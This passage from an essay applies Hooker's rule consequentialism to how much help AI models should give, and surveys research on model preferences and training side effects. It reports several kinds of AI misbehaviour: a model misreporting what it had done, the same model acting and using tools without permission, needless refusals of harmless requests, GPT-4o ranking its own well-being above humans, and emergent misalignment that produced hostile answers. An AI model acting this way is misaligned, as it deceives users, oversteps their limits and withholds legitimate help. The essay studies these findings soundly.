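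Concerns about error, control and trust limit a model's help differently from the way Hooker's rule limits a person's. His rule lets people stop once they have given up enough, whatever kind of help someone still needs. The concerns about a model depend little on how much it has already done. They are reasons not to act without permission, decide for other people or break confidences, but they are not reasons to stop answering a sick person's questions after a certain number of hours. The best code for a model might therefore set no upper limit on ordinary help that people want, and strict limits on help that they have not asked for.

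### Rules against harm

The disaster clause shows why the difference matters. In Hooker's example, someone must take another person's car without permission to reach a nuclear power plant in time to prevent a catastrophe. For people, Hooker and Fletcher apply the limit on total sacrifice to this clause too, but that limit would not restrict the duty of a model without welfare. Such a model would have a standing duty to break other rules wherever it believed a disaster was at stake, and famines and epidemics are always happening somewhere.

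A code for models would therefore need a different restriction on the clause. Because models can share the same mistakes, one option is for a model to warn people about a disaster and let them decide whether to break a rule. People would sometimes die because nobody answered the warning in time. Whether more would die this way than from mistaken interventions depends on how reliable the models are, and the answer could change as they improve.

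Rules against killing, stealing and lying don't depend on a limit to how much people must sacrifice for others. They rest mainly on people's need to be secure and to rely on one another. Even if a model should help far more than a person has to, that is no reason to let it deceive or rob people in order to help.

One argument for simple rules is weaker for trained AI systems. According to an old objection, rule consequentialism must keep adding exceptions, such as "don't steal except when stealing would do more good," until it requires the same acts as act consequentialism. Hooker answers that people would abuse so many exceptions, that others would lose their assurance that their property was safe, and that nobody could learn such a code with a reasonable amount of effort. A model might learn thousands of exceptions easily, and without desires of its own it might not be tempted to misuse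 them. But people would still lose that assurance, because they would need to know what to expect from the model, and they can't learn thousands of exceptions any more easily than before.

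## Evidence on what it costs to train models to help more

Training a language model to follow a strict rule of aid could be costly if the model already favored some people over others, or if the training damaged something else valuable. Researchers have looked for both problems, mostly to find out whether models are safe. Their experiments provide only indirect evidence about Hooker's premises, and some of the results depend heavily on how the researchers asked their questions.

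### Do models favor some people over others?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and required them to choose one from each pair by answering "A" or "B." The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. The more capable a model was, the better a single ranking of the outcomes predicted its choices.

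The researchers then worked out how a model trades off the lives of different groups. For each group they fitted a curve, *U(N) = a* ln *N + b*, where *N* is the number of lives saved, and looked for the numbers of lives that gave two groups the same *U*. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, treated about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

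GPT-4o ranking its own well-being first looks like a child's partiality, but its ranking of nationalities doesn't. An American company built the model, so that ranking can hardly be favoritism toward its own people. If the bias is real, the model probably learned it from its training text. That would make it more like a prejudice someone grew up with, which Hooker would not count as a reason for leniency.

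GPT-4o's apparent bias between nationalities may not be real. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries on two scales. On a four-point scale, which forced the model to lean one way, it again ranked some nationalities above others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair of countries. This doesn't quite settle the matter, because a model that has learned to call all lives equal would choose the midpoint whatever its other tendencies. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked directly. Still, a ranking that appears only when the model has to choose is weak evidence of partiality. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found the same problem across 24 models. When they could answer that they had no preference or that it depended, they did so in 48% to 100% of questions about their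 preferences.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences stay consistent as an option gradually improves. A model that prefers a new hospital to a new stadium, for example, should still prefer the hospital if it gets better. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. The standard version of GPT-5.4 was fully consistent in only 41% of these series, or 59% when it could reason before answering. The test is strict, because a single reversal counts as a failure for the whole series. But it is difficult to say how strongly a model favors someone if improving an option can make the model stop choosing it.

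Hooker's argument depends more on whether a preference affects what a model does. A child's wish for a bicycle makes a rule of sharing hard to teach because the wish affects how she behaves. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested seven models for a similar effect. They first determined how each model ranked outcomes, including how many people of a given nationality or religion someone would save. They then set writing tasks as competitions and told the model that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Three other models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome went with each.

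Entries written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to write better, since a plain instruction to make an effort produced the winning entry 77% of the time. When the sponsor would pay for something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written for no cause. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. So the ranking of nationalities had no visible effect on the models' work, but an aversion to harmful causes, which probably came from training, did.

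This suggests that a developer teaching impartial aid would not have to overcome the model's preferences about whose lives to save. The experiment doesn't test this directly, though, because a preference might make some training harder even if it has no effect on how well a model writes. Models may also have preferences about their work that do affect their behavior. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) let twenty models choose between tasks, required them to perform the tasks they chose, and found that all twenty had similar preferences. If strangers mostly needed help with tasks that models tend to avoid, a strict rule of aid would go against these preferences, and nobody has shown how hard they would be to overcome.

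Models could also be partial to AI itself. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues had models choose products and papers from pairs of descriptions, one written by a person and one by a model. The models usually chose the item described by a model, and did so more often than human judges did. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed the final version of the study, which had five models and also covered films. Each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

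Żatuchin also asked whether each model preferred its own writing to that of the other models. The difference was 1.9 percentage points, which is within the margin of error, and the study would almost certainly have detected a difference of five points. The models seem to favor the same kind of prose rather than their own writing in particular. This shared preference could still distort aid, because a model choosing between two charities might pick the one whose appeal a model had written, and people who can't afford such tools would lose out.

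All these studies are also limited as evidence about Hooker's second premise, because GPT-4o and the other assistants, unlike the untaught children in his comparison, had already had a good deal of training in how to behave. A preference found in a finished assistant might come from the human writing it learned from, its later training, or both.

There is also some evidence that such preferences are easy to change. Mazeika and colleagues simulated an assembly of citizens, using profiles from United States census data, and used a simple method to train a small model on the assembly's choices. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73% to 91% on choices held out for testing, and the model continued to act on its preferences about as often as before. The training changed the model's answers to questions about what it prefers, but this doesn't show that the model would help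 anyone more.

### What models lose when they learn restraint

Even if a model starts out impartial, training it to help more could damage something else in every copy. Developers have measured this kind of damage after safety training, which mostly teaches models to refuse harmful requests. They call it the safety tax, which *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines as the drop in a model's reasoning performance from before safety training to after.

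*Safety Tax* (2025) reports that training two reasoning models on a set of direct refusals lowered their reasoning accuracy by about 15 percentage points. The researchers expected a second set of examples, SafeChain, to reduce accuracy less because a reasoning model had written it. One of the two models did lose less accuracy with SafeChain, but it also became less safe than the others. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes from research on the two sets that better safety came with a greater loss of general ability.

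Hooker's argument depends on the cost rising with the strength of the disposition, but two sets of examples are too few to show how steeply it rises, and the sets also differ in style. Developers have since found ways to reduce the loss. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), these include training on shorter chains of reasoning and freezing the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning. According to the 2025 survey, a slight loss remained with the methods it covered. *SAVeR$^2$* presents its method as improving safety without reducing general ability.

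Hooker would count a loss of reasoning ability as an internalization cost, but it differs from the loss he worries about most, since a mother who became worse at arithmetic after a strict moral education would love her children as much as before. The safety tax measures the loss of a skill and doesn't show whether training changed the model's other dispositions.

Needless refusals are a closer match. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse harmless ones, such as a question about which household chemicals are unsafe to mix. Teaching it not to harm people has then weakened its disposition to help them, much as an impartial upbringing might weaken a parent's affection. But this is evidence about the cost of teaching restraint, not of teaching a model to help more. Teaching a rule that required more help might even reduce needless refusals, which would offset part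 of the cost of training. The danger is that it would also reduce justified refusals.

Training can also change a model's behavior in areas unrelated to what it was taught. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and didn't mention them. When asked a set of unrelated questions afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for flawed code to use in a computer security class, so the flawed code alone was not responsible. The examples seem to have taught the model something about what sort of assistant it was.

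Of these side effects, this one is the most like the weakened motives Hooker describes, because lessons in one kind of bad conduct damaged the model's honesty and concern for people in general. A rule of aid would teach good conduct, but it would still matter how the assistant helped in the training examples. Examples of it giving away a user's money without asking might teach the model to disregard people's wishes in other matters too, but there is no obvious reason to expect damage from examples of it suggesting a good charity and leaving the choice to the user. A demanding rule might therefore be risky to teach because of the methods it permits, and the amount of help it requires might make little difference.

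### Training on the good of humanity

The nearest thing to an experiment with a principle of aid is *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023). Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asked whether a model could learn to behave well from a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity."

Their method replaces most human feedback with feedback from another model. One model writes two answers to a question, and a second uses the principle to choose between them. A third learns from many of these choices to score answers, and its scores guide the assistant's training. The researchers compared this principle with others aimed at five specific faults, including stated desires for power and self-preservation.

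The scoring model trained on the general principle discouraged those faults slightly less well than the one trained on specific principles. Human judges found the assistant trained with its scores almost as harmless as one trained on a longer list of principles. Only the largest models could generalize from so short a principle, and the specific principles gave finer control over particular harms.

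Read literally, the principle is about as demanding as act consequentialism. Even if training a model on it had few bad effects, the tests could not show that demanding rules can be taught with few drawbacks. They measured whether the assistant was harmless, whether it helped the person who was asking, and whether it expressed a wish for things like power. None of them tested whether it would help a stranger unasked, so an assistant that had learned only to be polite and harmless could have done just as well.

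The short principle is also open to interpretation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses the researchers' warning that a model will fill in the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data. Those data include much conventional morality, which holds that people should help others but may also live their own lives. A model could therefore learn a mild duty from words that state an extreme one. The low cost of teaching the words would then not be evidence of what it costs to teach the extreme duty.

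*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) uses the principle as a one-rule constitution for robots, as a point of comparison for other systems. It also includes a longer version that requires the robot to put the good of humanity before its own interests. A robot with no interests would satisfy this requirement without sacrificing anything.

### Cheap repairs and a shelved model

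Instilling a disposition now takes far fewer resources than it did then, at least when developers can measure the disposition. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to correct ten faults, such as deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to trick a model into doing harm. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model for about half an hour at a time and learned from one another's results.

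For every fault, the best method improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. It also worked on a larger model. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers proposed a method, but the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

Five agents working for the full 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each, would cost $960, not counting the computers that train the model. Spread over a million copies of the model, that is about a tenth of a cent per copy. The one-time cost *F* of correcting a known fault is so small that it could hardly limit how much a model should help.

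The same agents did less well at removing faults completely. In runs that tested which parts of the system mattered, the complete system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap between the original model's flattery score and a perfect score. The researchers also applied the approach to an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model. That version scored 65% across all ten faults after training on about 2,400 examples, and the released version scored 72% after Anthropic's full training.

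To check for side effects, Chen and colleagues tested the small models on mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. They rejected a method only if it made the model clearly worse on one of these tests, so a method that caused small losses could pass. They acknowledge that the methods may also harm abilities they didn't measure. With the more capable model, they also rejected methods that made it refuse harmless requests more often or significantly worsened any of the ten faults. These faults include dishonesty and seeking power, so checking for them is a direct check for the kind of loss Hooker has in mind.

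None of the ten faults is a failure to help strangers, which would be harder to correct in this way. The agents need a score that they can try to raise. Researchers can test whether a model says something it has reason to think false, but to score a model for helping too little, they would first have to decide how much help is enough. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when a task is hard for people to judge, as this one is, automated research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be wrongly confident that they had succeeded.

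A month after Chen and colleagues' results, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to bring out in October 2026. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, following a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, says the company's tests found that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks and less prone to "model laziness," OpenAI's term for stopping short. But it was also more likely to carry on without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when this could be unsafe. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had and hadn't done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that "there's a trade-off" for anything regarding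 safety and alignment.

Here a stronger disposition to get things done for people appeared together with weaker dispositions to respect their limits and tell them the truth. If the first caused the others, the weakening would be a loss *L* in every copy of the model, and the best example so far of a machine counterpart to the weakened motives Hooker describes.

The evidence for a causal link is weak, however, and the reports give no figures. A new model differs from its predecessor in many ways, and OpenAI still planned to investigate why this one was worse. The model was also persisting on behalf of users who had asked for something, while Hooker's rule concerns people who may not have asked for anything. A model could be very generous with advice to strangers and still stop whenever a user told it to.

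The two findings are compatible. Agents can correct a fault with few resources once somebody has defined it and built a test, but a leading developer training for something else can still produce a model with the same kinds of fault. A limit on how much models should help would therefore have to come from losses like those OpenAI saw.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers already limit unrequested help. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to take special responsibility for not causing harm itself. It distinguishes this from intervening to prevent harms that nobody has asked Claude to address, which it limits in many ways. Anthropic also says that, for now, Claude should not report people's misconduct to outsiders without authorization, because its judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes could be serious, and society has no established way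 of dealing with AI whistleblowers. It also notes that copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes.

OpenAI's rules, called the Model Spec, reach a similar result in a different way. The December 2025 version lets the assistant pursue only goals that follow from its instructions and the Model Spec itself. The goals it must not adopt include acting as an enforcer of law or morality.

Both companies make an exception when someone's life is in danger. Claude should then give basic safety information or direct the person to emergency services, even if the business that deployed it has restricted it to other subjects. OpenAI's assistant should offer safety advice but admit that it may not understand the situation, and it should never try to intervene outside the conversation. These duties resemble Woollard's proposed separate rule for emergencies, but they require too little to raise the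 question of sacrifice.

The reasons for limiting unrequested help concern errors, people's control over their own affairs and the lack of suitable institutions. None of these is a teaching cost, since all of them would remain if a model could learn any rule instantly. Anthropic mentions something like a teaching cost elsewhere in the constitution, in explaining why it generally prefers cultivating judgment to imposing strict rules. A model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional matters, even when this does the person no good, might come to care more about protecting itself than about the person. This is very close to Hooker's concern about weakened motives, but Anthropic uses it to decide how to teach a model, and the concern gives no reason to ask for less help.

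### An experiment on the demands of aid

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies how much a rule of aid requires of a model. Researchers have measured what it takes to instill other dispositions, and how much reasoning ability models lose after being trained to refuse requests. The only evidence on whether training models to help more might make them less honest or restrained is the analogy with flawed code and one company's account of an unreleased model.

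The experiment would be far easier to run than its human equivalent. A developer could train separate versions of one model to spend 1%, 10% or 50% of their working time on strangers' problems. Another version would get the same amount of training on unrelated material, because any extra training can change a model. The developer would record how much training each version needed to follow its rule reliably, then test all the versions for honesty, reasoning, needless refusals and respect for users' instructions.

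If honesty fell a little under the 10% rule and a great deal under the 50% rule, that would fit Hooker's view that the cost of teaching people a rule rises with how much it demands. If honesty fell by the same amount under all three rules, the loss would give no reason to prefer a less demanding one.
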